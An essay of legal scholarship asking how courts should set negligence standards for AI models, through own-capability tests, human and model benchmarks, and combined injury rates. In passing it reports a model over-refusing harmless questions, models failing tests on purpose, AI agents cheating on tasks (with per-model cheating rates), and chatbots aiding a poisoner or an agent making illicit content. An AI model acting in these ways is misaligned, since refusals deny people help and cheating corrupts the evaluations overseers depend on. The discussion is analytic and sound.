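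Whether a model can do a task also depends on how broadly the task is defined. Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail for lack of capability, because the models solve nearly every family of questions at least once. That measure seems generous, since one correct answer in sixteen is enough to pass a family. A model could pass while getting three of the four questions wrong every time. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question. Models failed that question in 78 of 108 attempts and the other three in 11 of 324. Those models could do the task if the task is the family, but perhaps not if it is the single question. A claimant will therefore describe the task broadly, and a firm will describe it narrowly, because any consistent failure counts as an inability if the task is described narrowly enough.

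The team chose questions that earlier models had got wrong, so the scores don't show how often models fail in everyday use. They are better evidence of how much the same model's performance changes with its settings. Rerunning a model to settle a lawsuit may not be possible, because the model may have been replaced. The team used Gemini 3.5 Flash to help select questions in the summer of 2026, but had to leave it out of the November results because requests for it by then went to its successor.

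It is unclear which of a model's results should set the standard. Holding a model to its best result under strong elicitation is like holding a family doctor to the diagnosis she could have reached after a week in a library. Holding it to its typical result in the product makes the standard almost empty, because a model's failure rate will nearly always match its typical failure rate. A firm could also lower that standard by writing a bad prompt. The result the user paid for is a fair guide to what the user could expect, but the patient at the pharmacy chose neither the model nor the setting.

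A court could learn more by comparing what the model did as deployed with what it would have done after some affordable change than by looking at either result alone. The gap between the two varies by model and by type of question. More reasoning effort raised Astra's floor by 18 points, but Gemini 4 Neon scored 86.8% at low effort and 85.8% at its highest setting, which is no real difference even though the highest setting used more than twelve times as much reasoning. For Gemini 4 Carbon, more effort raised the floor from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on questions about what a picture shows. A firm that ran Carbon at low effort would therefore have left much of its ability unused on the first kind of question and very little on the second.

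### Knowledge, skill and disposition

A model can have knowledge but lack the skill of applying it unprompted. For example, it may answer correctly every time someone asks whether two drugs interact, yet fail to mention the interaction when the same drugs appear in a list of twelve. Kelly and colleagues found errors of this sort. In about 8% of wrong answers, a model gave the textbook answer to a familiar puzzle that the team had altered, or accepted a false premise. In another 132 cases, models made mistakes while carrying out simple procedures on text, and in 42 of those the model worked out the right result but gave a different final answer. Most of these mistakes came from the smallest models.

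*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) discusses an accident in October 2023 in which a driverless car operated by Cruise dragged a pedestrian who was trapped underneath it. The sensors had detected and tracked the pedestrian, but the software misclassified the collision, failed to register that someone was pinned beneath the car, and carried out its routine for pulling over. The verdict under an own-capability standard could depend on which part of the car the court tested, because the sensors could perceive the pedestrian but the software that interpreted their data perhaps could not.

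Mukherjee and Chang would let courts use what a system could predict as evidence of what its developer should have foreseen. They include "embedded knowledge", meaning what a model has absorbed from its training data. This goes too far if it covers everything in the data. A large language model's training text discusses almost every known danger, so nearly any harmful mistake would look like a failure to use that knowledge. The system's own logs, which they also count as evidence, are much better. If the logs contained a high risk score for a conversation, the system had applied a relevant fact to that case, not just stored it. A developer that ignored such a warning can hardly argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

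Capability also differs from disposition, which is what a model tends to do when it is able to do otherwise. Suppose that two chatbots each give advice about doses to a user who is clearly planning to poison a relative. Engineers later show the conversation to both models and ask whether it is dangerous. The first says yes 99 times in 100, while the second hardly ever does. The harm is the same, but under an own-capability standard only the first chatbot would be at fault. Its developer could train it to refuse when it recognises a danger, or could block the reply whenever a separate check flags danger. Neither would help the second chatbot, which needs more ability or a human reviewer.

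The opposite failure is refusing when there is no danger. A safety stop or content filter kept Claude Opus 5.5 from answering on 1.6% of attempts at the exam's harmless questions. Kelly and colleagues counted these as failures, which is reasonable because a refusal doesn't help the person asking. Counting them as correct would have raised the model's floor from 63.0% to 67.4%. But a blocked answer is poor evidence of what a model can do, and so is a test that the model fails on purpose.

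### The argument for expecting more of an abler model

Judging a model by its own capability means, in part, that an abler model should have to do better. The argument for this has three premises: more ability makes harm easier to avoid, people rely on the ability a model has, and leaving ability unused is a failure of care.

Ben-Shahar and Porat support the first premise with an example about people. An accident costs the victim $100, and its probability depends on how much care the injurer takes. For each level of care, a skilled injurer pays half the average cost and an unskilled one pays 1.5 times the average. Each total below is the cost of care plus the expected harm.

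| Level of care | Chance of an accident | Skilled injurer | Unskilled injurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 22% | $3 + $22 = $25 | $9 + $22 = $31 |
| Medium | 10% | $8 + $10 = $18 | $24 + $10 = $34 |
| High | 2% | $13 + $2 = $15 | $39 + $2 = $41 |

The total is lowest when the skilled person takes high care and the unskilled person takes low care. AI can fit this pattern. Strong catches the interaction 98% of the time with one run. Weak would need 77 runs to do as well, even if its misses were independent and a single alarm among those runs were enough to stop the prescription.

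Greater ability can also make a precaution less useful. Korsmo (2024), in *Tailoring the Negligence Standard and a New Model of Injurer Skill*, assumes that a good driver causes fewer accidents than a bad one who takes the same care. If so, extra care by the good driver may prevent fewer accidents. Suppose a pharmacist reviews the model's work and catches 90% of what it misses. Over 10,000 prescriptions with the interaction, the pharmacist would catch 8,550 of Weak's misses but only 180 of Strong's. The pharmacy with the better model therefore has less reason to pay for the pharmacist. The first premise holds for precautions that use the model's ability, but it often fails for precautions that make up for a lack of it.

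The premise about reliance is partly right. A pharmacy that buys Strong may cut back on human checks because Strong is good. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) thought that people who publish a language model's claims about others must verify them first, but that users might reasonably trust some future models that rarely fabricated claims. If better models justify less checking, someone else should be responsible for the errors that users no longer look for. But people rely on what they believe a model can do, and a patient who has never heard of Strong relies on the pharmacy. Reliance also requires consistency, because a customer cannot plan around an ability that appears in three attempts out of four.

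For people, the last premise is well supported by case law. New York's highest court held in 1968 that a doctor should use "whatever superior knowledge, skill and intelligence he has", even where the profession's ordinary practice requires less. Courts are inconsistent about this outside medicine. Ben-Shahar and Porat cite a 1974 Maryland decision that approved an instruction not to hold a professional racing driver to a higher standard. AI raises a more basic difficulty, because it is often unclear what it means for a model to leave its ability unused.

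### When every lapse looks like a breach

At the two pharmacies, an own-capability standard comes close to strict liability for Strong's firm and lets Weak's firm off altogether.

Negligence law already holds a careful driver liable for running one red light in thirty years, so strictness alone is not a conclusive objection to the own-capability standard. But the standard is odd because it is strict only with models that are good at the task, whereas the careful driver is liable on the same terms as everyone else.

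Defenders of the standard can reply that tort law requires people only to make reasonable use of superior qualities. Whether this helps depends on what "use" means for a model, and it is easiest to test on particular lapses. Suppose that Strong missed the interaction because the pharmacy ran it at low effort. Someone chose that setting, and a court can ask whether the choice was reasonable. If the success rate would have been p′ at a higher setting instead of p, the change was worth making when

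B < (p′ − p) × L,

where B is the extra cost per attempt and L is the loss from a failure. Astra's single-try score on the exam rose by 2.9 percentage points between its low and highest settings. If each error cost a dollar, the extra reasoning would be worth up to 2.9 cents a question. If each error led to a $100,000 injury, it would be worth up to $2,900, and saving on reasoning would be very hard to defend.

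Suppose Strong identified the interaction in its reasoning but approved the prescription in its final answer. A pharmacist who wrote a correct note and then ticked the wrong box would probably be negligent. Here too, a precaution is easy to identify. The software could compare the final answer with the reasoning and send any mismatch to a person.

Finally, suppose that the firm had used the best affordable settings, run Strong twice and checked for mismatches, and Strong still missed the interaction. No reasonable use of its ability would have made a difference. The reply therefore succeeds in keeping liability from covering every lapse, but it does so by changing the question from whether Strong could have caught the interaction to whether someone left out a step worth taking. To decide which steps were worth taking, the court needs the Hand formula or something like it. Strong's 98 in 100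 shows on its own only that the miss was unusual, but the court can use it as evidence of what such a step would have achieved.

### Who pays when the model is weak

The standard is harder to defend when it excuses less capable models. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, describes what would follow if the law had accepted Menlove's plea that he was not clever enough to stack hay safely. An inept person would owe others less care, and those others would have to take special precautions against him. Menlove's neighbours could at least see the haystack, but the patient at Weak's pharmacy has no comparable warning and would have to learn pharmacology to protect herself.

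By Ben-Shahar and Porat's own figures, a personalised rule lowers the total cost to society but increases the harm to victims as a group. With equal numbers of skilled and unskilled injurers, a uniform rule of medium care costs society $26 per person on average, and a personalised rule costs $23. Average spending on care falls from $16 to $11, which more than accounts for the saving, but the average chance of an accident rises from 10% to 12%. Under the personalised rule, someone who meets an unskilled injurer faces eleven times the risk of someone who meets a skilled one. None of the victims could recover damages, because every injurer has met the required standard.

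Ben-Shahar and Porat's answer depends on a distinction between skill and riskiness. Skill is how easily a person can take a precaution, and riskiness is how much danger the person creates at a given level of care. It may be wasteful to make a driver who is hopeless with gadgets install a complicated safety device. But a driver with poor eyesight is more dangerous at every speed and ought to drive more slowly than other people. Someone who is both unskilled and dangerous would not need the device but would need to take other strong precautions. Ben-Shahar and Porat think adjusting the standard to riskiness is easier to defend in many situations than adjusting it to skill.

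Weak's failure to catch the interaction 95 times in 100 is much more like poor eyesight than like trouble with a gadget. Under their approach, the firm might not have to run Weak 77 times, which would be a clumsy way to catch the interaction, but it would have to do something else, such as pay a pharmacist or use another model. A rule that excuses whatever a model cannot do is therefore cruder than the best theory of personalised negligence, and that theory does not support the excuse Weak's firm wants.

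### Intentions, goals and consciousness

In ordinary legal usage, as CALI explains, a subjective standard concerns what a defendant actually thought, knew or intended, so calling a standard for AI "subjective" can suggest that a court must find a mental state in the model. Ayres and Balkin, two Yale law professors, argue that such standards are wrong for AI because present systems lack intentions in the human sense. If liability required a guilty state of mind, people could escape it by using AI.

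Ayres and Balkin also argue that the main reasons for subjective standards do not apply to software. American law makes a public figure who sues for defamation prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded its truth. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court required prosecutors in online threat cases to show that the defendant had some understanding of the statements' threatening effect. Both rules protect people who might otherwise keep quiet for fear of being sued or prosecuted. An AI program has no liberty to protect and does not censor itself out of fear. They would therefore presume that programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions, and would hold the people and companies that use them to objective standards. In general, they say, nobody should owe a lower duty of care because they replaced a human agent with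 an AI.

They compared a language model that invents criminal accusations to a defective product rather than a careless journalist, because models do not investigate before they answer. That was no longer true of all models by 2026, when Mukherjee and Chang described systems that search the web and synthesise what they find. If a system can check an accusation before repeating it but doesn't, it is much more like a careless journalist.

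Others reject the claim that AI lacks intentions. Ramakrishnan argues that an AI agent that can pursue ends in service of its goals can have an intention in the relevant sense, and that consciousness is "another matter". If a model hired a hitman, a court could treat the act much as it would if a person had done it. Mukherjee and Chang would look for evidence of purpose in what the developer built, such as the reward function that training optimised. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) draws on experiments in which AI agents kept pursuing goals, and proposes factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI's conduct as intentional. Neither proposal would make the AI a legal person.

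The disagreement matters less than it might seem for an own-capability standard, which is subjective only in that it depends on the individual model. Engineers can count how often Strong catches a drug interaction without supposing that it has a mind, just as they can measure a crane's lifting capacity. Strong and Weak have the same goal at their pharmacies and differ only in how often they achieve it.

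Ayres and Balkin's argument therefore gives a good reason not to lower the duty of care for Weak, but no reason to ignore what Strong can do. Objective standards for people already take extra skill into account, as does the agency-law duty of care that *Governing AI Agents* (2025) applies to AI.

Intention matters more for the two chatbots that advised the poisoner. On Ramakrishnan's view, a court could treat the first chatbot's conduct as closer to an intentional wrong than to a lapse if it recognised the plan and helped in order to further it. Recognition alone would not prove this, since the chatbot might only have been trying to give a helpful answer. Under Ayres and Balkin's presumption, a court would not need to decide what the chatbot intended. The presumption would also cover the second chatbot, which did not recognise the plan, as long as the harm was reasonably foreseeable.

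## Judging a model against people, other models or both

The patient at Weak's pharmacy loses under an own-capability standard because Weak hardly ever catches the interaction, but under a peer benchmark she can reply that almost any competent pharmacist would have caught it. A court that uses a peer benchmark can avoid deciding what a model "can" do, but it has to choose a reference class (the group it compares the model with) and a way to turn that group's performance into a pass mark. Either choice can change the verdict for the same model.

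### A computer in the reasonable person's place

The best-known proposal for a human benchmark, *The Reasonable Computer* (Abbott, 2018), starts from an inconsistency. If a crane operator misjudges where to put down a steel frame and drops it on a passer-by, the victim has to prove that the operator was careless. If a computer runs the crane and makes the same mistake, Abbott expected courts to treat the computer as a defective product and hold its supplier strictly liable. The same accident would then cost more when a machine causes it, which would discourage firms from automating even where automation would save lives.

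Abbott would exempt a supplier from strict liability if the supplier could prove that its computer is, on average, safer than a person at the task. The court would then apply negligence law and compare what the computer did with what a reasonable person would have done in its place. The supplier would still pay any damages. The quality of the software's design would not matter, since a victim cares only about how the computer acted. Abbott (2020), in *Reasonable Robots*, repeated the proposal and argued that judging what a computer did would be simpler than judging its design.

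A system's average performance determines only which liability rule applies. Abbott gives the example of software that reads medical images better than doctors overall but is poor at spotting lung cancer. Because of its overall record, the supplier is judged under a negligence standard in every case, including lung cancer cases. But if the software misses a tumour that a physician should have found, the supplier will probably be liable. Similarly, Strong's firm would qualify for negligence if Strong outperformed pharmacists across all prescriptions, but it would probably still be liable for the one interaction that Strong missed. Suppliers would escape liability mainly for mistakes that a reasonable person would also have made.

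A supplier could also lose the benefit of the negligence standard. If Tesla predicted one death per 200 million miles and its cars then caused one per 50 million, Abbott would hold Tesla strictly liable again, even if it had made the prediction in good faith. Abbott considered accepting good faith as an excuse but decided against it, partly because suppliers might then monitor their cars less carefully.

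The inconsistency may be smaller than Abbott thought. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, notes that American "strict" liability for defective designs has moved towards negligence, so that a victim must show a reasonable alternative design. If so, the proposal might help victims more than suppliers, because it is much easier to show that a competent driver would have braked than to show how an engineer should have built a neural network differently.

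Abbott's more radical claim is that once computers are safer than people and practical to use, courts should judge a human defendant by what a computer would have done. In Abbott's example, a child runs into the road 150 feet ahead of a car travelling at 40 miles per hour. An automated car of the same model would stop in about 100 feet, so a human driver who hit the child would be liable. But a driver who takes a second and a half to react travels about 88 feet before braking and needs roughly another 80 to stop on a dry road, so many attentive drivers would hit the child.

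Abbott accepts that the computer standard would make drivers close to strictly liable, but replies that below-average drivers are already in that position. Mrs Weston, the learner driver in *Nettleship*, was held liable even though she was doing her best. The computer standard would not apply where automation was unavailable, too expensive or ruled out by, for example, a legal requirement for a human operator. People who value driving could continue to drive and pay for the accidents they cause.

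The comparison with Mrs Weston is limited because she could have become a competent driver, whereas no amount of practice would give a person a computer's reaction time. If the driver did anything wrong, it was choosing to drive when a safer car was available. Abbott considered judging the choice to drive instead, and conceded that this would fit existing negligence law better. But it could punish people for driving when they are the safer option. Suppose automated cars are generally ten times safer than people but only half as safe on ice. A careful driver who skids on black ice would be liable for not using the automated car, although it would have been more likely to crash. This is a real problem, but courts could reduce it by considering what the driver knew about the weather before setting off.

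### Which human driver?

The average driver is a much easier standard to meet than the reasonable one. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses the harder standard, requiring ministers to publish safety principles framed so that authorised self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The Law Commissions, whose work led to the Act, had also consulted on a weaker option under which a vehicle only had to be safer than the average human driver. The Act's standard concerns whether a vehicle may use the roads. A separate 2018 statute covers compensation after a crash and makes insurers pay the victims of self-driving cars without proof of fault.

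Nobody keeps crash statistics for careful and competent drivers as a group. The largest body of evidence compares automated cars with ordinary drivers. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. It found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026).

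To make the human crash rate comparable with Waymo's, the company's researchers have built it from police records of crashes involving ordinary passenger vehicles in the areas where Waymo operates. They give more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because busy city streets have more crashes per mile than quiet ones. They also raise the human rate to allow for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, which American regulators put at about 32% of the total. This correction modestly favours Waymo. Without it, an 82% reduction would become about 74%.

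Waymo probably has fewer injury crashes than careful drivers too, though by less than the 82% by which it beats the average driver. If the average human rate is 100, Waymo's is 18. If careless driving caused half of all human injury crashes but made up only a small share of the miles, careful drivers would have a rate of about 50, and Waymo's would still be 64% lower. Careless driving would have to cause more than four-fifths of the crashes for careful drivers to do as well as Waymo. The official finding Abbott cites, that 94% of crashes involve human error, doesn't show that carelessness causes that many, because careful people make errors too.

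There is much less evidence about deaths. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers might have had about three over the 270 million miles that Waymo analysed. That is too few to tell a fleet that halves the risk of death from one that leaves it unchanged. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* criticises the industry for claiming success before it has statistical confidence about fatality rates, and points out that a software update can introduce a major safety problem after years of good results.

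The same article treats a fall in total harm as a minimum requirement, because total harm can fall while the risk rises in some places or for some groups. Abbott is less worried about this, and would still count automated cars as safer if they hit white cars more often but had fewer collisions overall, provided that the collisions with white cars were no worse than others. That is easy to accept for white cars, but it would be much harder to accept if the extra collisions involved children or people in wheelchairs, who cannot avoid belonging to the group at greater risk.

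Passengers may also expect more from a taxi than from a private car. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* observes that people judge a bus driver who hits a student near a school much more severely than an ordinary motorist who does the same. The article partly supports holding automated cars to the standard for professional drivers, but objects that this standard relies on reasonableness without explaining how to apply that concept to a machine.

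A capable model could get much worse and still meet even a professional benchmark. Strong's misses could rise fivefold before it did worse than competent pharmacists. This is why Diamantis thinks comparing AI only with people sets too low a bar for tasks on which AI can and should outperform them.

### Comparing models with one another

A court could instead compare algorithms with other algorithms. *How Can I Tell if My Algorithm Was Reasonable?* (Chagal-Feferkorn, 2021) sets out a "reasonable algorithm" standard, a counterpart to the reasonable person or professional that allows for the differences between human and algorithmic decisions. Chagal-Feferkorn had earlier objected that the law treats algorithms as mere tools, so a misdiagnosed patient faces different rules depending on whether a doctor or a program made the diagnosis. One difference between human and algorithmic decisions is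 how much information a program can process. As Mukherjee and Chang read Chagal-Feferkorn's work, that capacity should determine what the program's operator ought to foresee.

Jurors know from experience roughly how a reasonable person behaves, but they have no similar sense of algorithms, so the parties would probably bring evidence of how other models perform. Abbott also expected courts to eventually compare AI systems with each other, for example by judging a self-driving Audi against the stopping times of self-driving Volvos. The benchmark could be the industry's customary, average or safest technology, and Abbott did not choose among them.

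That choice can matter a great deal. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests that shows how often AI agents cheat on their tasks across 25 scenarios. Cheating is different from causing injury, but the figures show how a benchmark works when models vary widely. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, cheating in 0.8% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Grok 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rates, at 50.9% and 62.8%. Suppose these five models are the whole reference class, and a model passes if it is no worse than the benchmark.

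| Benchmark | Highest rate that passes | Models that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Best model | 0.8% | Astra |
| Median | 8.0% | Astra, Fable and Neon |
| Mean | 25.3% | Astra, Fable and Neon |

If the best model is the benchmark, four of the five fail, and the second-best model would always fail however good it was. The median and the mean lead to the same verdicts here, but only because no model falls between 8.0% and 25.3%. If a sixth model cheated in 20% of its runs, it would pass against the new mean of 24.4% but fail against the new median of 14%.

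The choice of models to compare matters as much as the choice of statistic. A victim's lawyer might argue that Grok and Flash are so unreliable that no careful firm would use them for the task. Without them, the mean falls to 4.3% and the median to 4.1%. Neon, which passed only because the comparison included these two much worse models, then fails on both measures.

Neon could also get much worse without failing. If its own rate rose, the mean would rise too, and Neon would stay below the mean until it cheated in nearly 30% of runs. With the median as the standard, Neon would pass until its rate rose above Grok's 50.9%, because it is the middle model of the five and its own rate is the median.

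Comparing models only with one another also can't show that a whole industry is doing badly. If every model cheated a tenth as often, or if those with rates low enough to double did so without changing the order, the ranking and the verdict under the median would stay the same. Courts have long refused to let most industries set their own standard in this way, as they did with the tugboat owners in *The T.J. Hooper*. Evidence about other models can still help show that a developer could do better. Astra's low rate is evidence of this in the scenarios Gray Swan used, and a firm whose model cheats in half its runs there should have to explain why it didn't do better.

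### A combined rate for people and AI

Diamantis would put people and AI systems into one reference class, and treat an AI as negligent if it causes injury more often than the class average for the same activity. That average takes account of how much of the activity each actor does. Dickinson quotes a version that refers to the amount of harm instead of the frequency of injury. The two versions could give different results for a car that has fewer but worse crashes.

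In Corporate Crime Reporter's *Mihailis Diamantis on a Negligence Standard for AI*, an interview from 2024, Diamantis said that a company is liable for the accidents its self-driving cars cause if they have more accidents per mile than the current baseline, but not if they have fewer, even when a car malfunctions and kills someone. Diamantis would use the average alone to decide liability, whereas Abbott would use it to decide whether negligence law applies and then judge the particular accident.

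In a hypothetical example of the test, people cause 4 injuries per million miles, self-driving system A causes 1, and self-driving system B causes 2.5. At first people do nearly all the driving, and later A does most of it.

| | Injuries per million miles | Share of early traffic | Share of later traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4 | 90% | 20% |
| A | 1 | 5% | 70% |
| B | 2.5 | 5% | 10% |
| **Combined rate** | | **3.775** | **1.75** |

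The combined rate in early traffic is 0.9 × 4 + 0.05 × 1 + 0.05 × 2.5 = 3.775, and both systems are below it. In later traffic it is 0.2 × 4 + 0.7 × 1 + 0.1 × 2.5 = 1.75. A still passes, but B now fails even though its cars are as safe as before. Over 10 million miles, B's cars injure 25 people, who could recover damages from B's developer in later traffic but not in early traffic.

Diamantis sees this tightening as an advantage, because the law would hold AI to a higher standard as algorithms improve and spread. That seems right, though incomplete, since a system that was a clear improvement when almost everyone drove themselves may be a poor choice once a much safer one is widely available.

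Another claimed advantage is that firms would have a reason to release all the algorithms that make people safer overall, and only those, but this doesn't always hold. Suppose that without B, people would drive B's 10% of the later traffic. The combined rate would be 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.9. B makes the roads safer by lowering the rate to 1.75, yet it fails the test. If A would have driven those miles instead, the rate without B would be 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.6, so B makes the roads more dangerous. Whether B improves safety depends on which drivers it replaces, and a comparison with the overall average doesn't account for that.

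The tightening can also go into reverse. Suppose A's developer cuts back on maintenance and A's injury rate rises from 1 to some higher number a. With the later traffic shares, A passes as long as

a < 0.2 × 4 + 0.7a + 0.1 × 2.5,

which simplifies to 0.3a < 1.05, or a < 3.5. A could therefore injure almost three and a half times as many people as before and still count as reasonable. A reader who saw only the combined rate of 1.75 would expect A to fail as soon as it passed that figure. But A does 70% of the driving, so it largely sets its own benchmark, and each extra injury per million miles in A's record raises the combined rate by 0.7. If A's rate rose to 3.4, the combined rate would be 3.43. Injuries across all traffic would have nearly doubled, no AI developer would be liable for any of them, and B would pass again without having changed anything.

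### Two objections from Ramakrishnan

Ramakrishnan argues that statistical baselines can be a circular test of whether a model was "negligent". Suppose nearly all competent doctors use a model M to diagnose some illness, and M makes a mistake that harms a patient, who sues M's developer. If the court compares M's error rate with that of competent doctors, it is mostly comparing M with itself. M will pass almost automatically, and the patient will have to show that her own doctor was careless.

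Suppose that doctors working alone get this diagnosis wrong 10 times in 100 and M gets it wrong 6 times. If 95% of doctors follow M, the profession's error rate is 0.95 × 6 + 0.05 × 10 = 6.2 in 100, and M passes. If an update then makes M wrong 9 times in 100, the profession's rate rises to 9.05 and M still passes. Once every doctor follows M, the profession's error rate always equals M's, so M passes however often it is wrong.

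A combined benchmark is also vulnerable to this, because its total still consists mostly of M's own results. It does have the practical advantage that nobody needs to decide whether a doctor who follows M counts as a human or an AI, since both go into the same total.

The other problem is that general-purpose models do many things for which there is no natural comparison group. Ramakrishnan imagines a general assistant that runs a smart home, malfunctions and burns the house down. Human housekeepers don't do the same job, and there is no accident rate for people who control heating, locks and ovens at once through software. Another example is a coding agent that is asked for a near-perfect replacement for a banned video site and fills it with illicit pornography that the agent made itself. A court would struggle to compare this with how often human programmers do the same.

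Other AI systems don't provide an obvious reference class either. A court could limit the class to models with the same architecture, or to models that use the same amount of computing time to answer. It could compare models alone, or whole systems that include the surrounding software. If another company wrote that software, it is unclear why that company's work should affect the standard for the company that trained the model. Ramakrishnan thinks there is often no principled reason to choose one class over another.

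This objection is strong against using a baseline everywhere but much weaker for ordinary, repeated tasks. Thousands of pharmacists check prescriptions for dangerous interactions, and both Strong and Weak can check the same prescriptions. Someone still has to decide whether the comparison class includes hospital pharmacists or trainees, but courts already accept similar vagueness in negligence cases when they compare a heart surgeon with other heart surgeons.

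### Can better benchmarks answer the objections?

Since A distorts the combined rate by being part of it, an obvious repair is to leave the defendant out. Surprisingly, this changes nothing. Write s for the defendant's share of the activity, a for its injury rate and o for everyone else's average rate. The defendant passes the combined test when

a < s × a + (1 − s) × o.

If we subtract s × a from both sides and divide by 1 − s, we get a < o. So A passes the combined test exactly when it is safer than the average of everyone else, whatever its share of the traffic. In the later traffic, that average is (0.2 × 4 + 0.1 × 2.5) ÷ 0.3 = 3.5, which matches the limit above.

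Leaving A out would at least make the limit visible, because a regulator would see 3.5 instead of a reassuring 1.75. It also makes a difference when the benchmark is a median. In the five-model example, the median of the four models other than Neon is 27.5%, so Neon would fail long before it reached Grok's 50.9%. But no version of this repair stops a very good model from declining towards the level of poor peers.

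A frozen baseline does stop it. If the court fixes the benchmark at last year's combined rate of 1.75, A fails as soon as its rate goes above that. Most of the driving behind that figure was A's, so the baseline partly holds A to what it has shown it can do. This is a mild form of own-capability standard, because human drivers and B pull the figure up, so A can get somewhat worse before it fails.

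The date of the freeze then matters, because a baseline fixed in the early traffic would be 3.775, which is more lenient towards A than the moving one. The benchmark could instead move down each year but never up, which would keep the tightening that Diamantis wants and remove the loosening. It would still need adjustments, because if A's cars start working in a city with icy winters, their injury rate may rise although nobody has been careless.

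Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer* discusses a fixed threshold that requires automated cars to be ten times safer than people. It argues that, if Waymo's figures are real, Waymo would lose only "the freedom to backslide". Whether Waymo would meet the threshold depends on which crashes it covers. The 82% reduction in injury crashes of all kinds is roughly a five-and-a-half-fold improvement, which would not be enough. The newsletter also reports the strongest objection to such a high bar. Researchers at RAND found in 2017 that allowing automated cars on the road when they are only somewhat better than people would save more lives over thirty years than waiting for a 75% or 90% improvement. A threshold for permission to operate therefore has to be lower than one that only stops an established system from getting worse.

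Annual figures can also hide a bad software update. Suppose A causes 1 injury per million miles for eleven months, then 6 per million for one month after an update, with the same mileage each month. Its average for the year is about 1.4, which is below the frozen 1.75. Courts could judge each version separately, but a new version will have driven few miles, so its rate will be uncertain.

Freezing the baseline also helps with Ramakrishnan's doctors. A court could compare M with the doctors' error rate before they began using it, which was 10 in 100. That figure would become outdated as medicine changed and as doctors lost the habit of making the diagnosis themselves. Doctors could instead diagnose the same cases without M for the test, much as experts could give the disputed prescription to pharmacists who haven't seen how Strong or Weak handled it. This avoids the circularity as long as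 some doctors can still do the work alone.

A model and people should also be compared on the same task under the same conditions. Otherwise, even a large, honestly reported data set can mislead. Suppose people do half their driving on easy roads, where they cause 2 injuries per million miles, and half on hard roads, where they cause 6. Their average is 4. A system called C does 90% of its driving on easy roads, where it causes 2.5 injuries per million miles, and 10% on hard roads, where it causes 7. C's average is 2.95, so it looks much safer than people, even though it is more dangerous on both kinds of road. Waymo's researchers weight their human data by location to avoid this kind of error.

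Narrower classes, however, contain fewer accidents and make it easier for each side to pick one that favours its case. B's lawyers might look for the roads or hours where B does best, while a victim's lawyers would look for the junction where it does worst. A fair rule would probably need someone to set the categories before any lawsuit, using differences that affect how hard the task is. The categories would also have to be broad enough to contain a useful number of cases.

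Task-level comparison does not help with the burnt house or the pornographic website, because nobody performs those tasks often enough, in similar enough conditions, to produce a rate to compare. A court could still ask whether the developer had tested how the assistant behaves when a sensor fails, or had limited what it could do with an oven. Ramakrishnan treats the developer's own negligence as the ultimate question.

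### "Similarly safe or safer" models in Europe

The European Union already uses a comparison between models, although for a different purpose. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security covers risks from the most powerful models, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A developer can do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a suitable reference model. The developer can, for example, skip the independent outside evaluation that the code otherwise expects.

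The comparison covers one risk at a time, so a model may qualify with respect to cyberattacks but not biological weapons. For each risk, the developer must not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause harm. The new model must score no more than negligibly higher than the reference model on relevant capability tests. The developer must also know of no change in the model's design, behaviour or safeguards that would be likely to increase the risk.

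The code avoids several of the problems with averages by having a developer compare its model with a particular reference model. Many bad models therefore can't make a mediocre one look acceptable, and a popular model can't lower the benchmark by getting worse. The reference model must have gone through a full risk assessment or have been on the market before the code appeared, and there must be no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The developer must also know the reference model well enough to make the comparison. That will often mean using one of its own earlier models, since companies rarely share the necessary details with competitors.

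Applying this test unchanged to negligence would be a mistake. Under the code, a high score counts against a model because the tests measure abilities that someone could misuse, whereas a pharmacy patient needs the model to score high. Weak might well be "similarly safe" to an older model on biological weapons because it knows so little about chemistry, but it would still miss the drug interaction 95 times in 100.

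The code also lets developers disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially raise the risk. If a developer used each new model as the reference for the next, many minor increases could add up to a large one. The requirement that a reference model has had its own full assessment guards against this, as long as developers and regulators don't let those assessments become comparisons with the previous model.

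## Judging the developer instead of the model

A court that is judging the people who built a model has less need for a baseline for the model itself. Ramakrishnan argues that courts should take this approach and ask whether the developer behaved reasonably in releasing a model that might do harm. Under this approach, the model's own care or carelessness matters only as far as it bears on the developer's conduct.

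### Careful models and careless developers

Suppose a chatbot tells a user that a certain mushroom is edible, and the user eats one and becomes seriously ill. If the model made the answer up, a court could compare it with a professional who invents facts for a client. But the model may have taken the answer from a faulty reference database that its developer supplied. To decide whether the model was negligent, the court would then have to consider whether it should have distrusted the database, or even its own developer. Ramakrishnan finds it absurd that the developer could escape liability because the model relied on the database reasonably. If the developer was careless in supplying the database, it should normally be liable even then.

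The same thing could happen at the pharmacy. Suppose Strong checks prescriptions against a list of drug interactions that its firm has not updated for two years, and it misses one that doctors discovered last year. Strong used the list perfectly, and a pharmacist with the same list would have missed the interaction too. The firm was still careless if updating the list would have been cheap.

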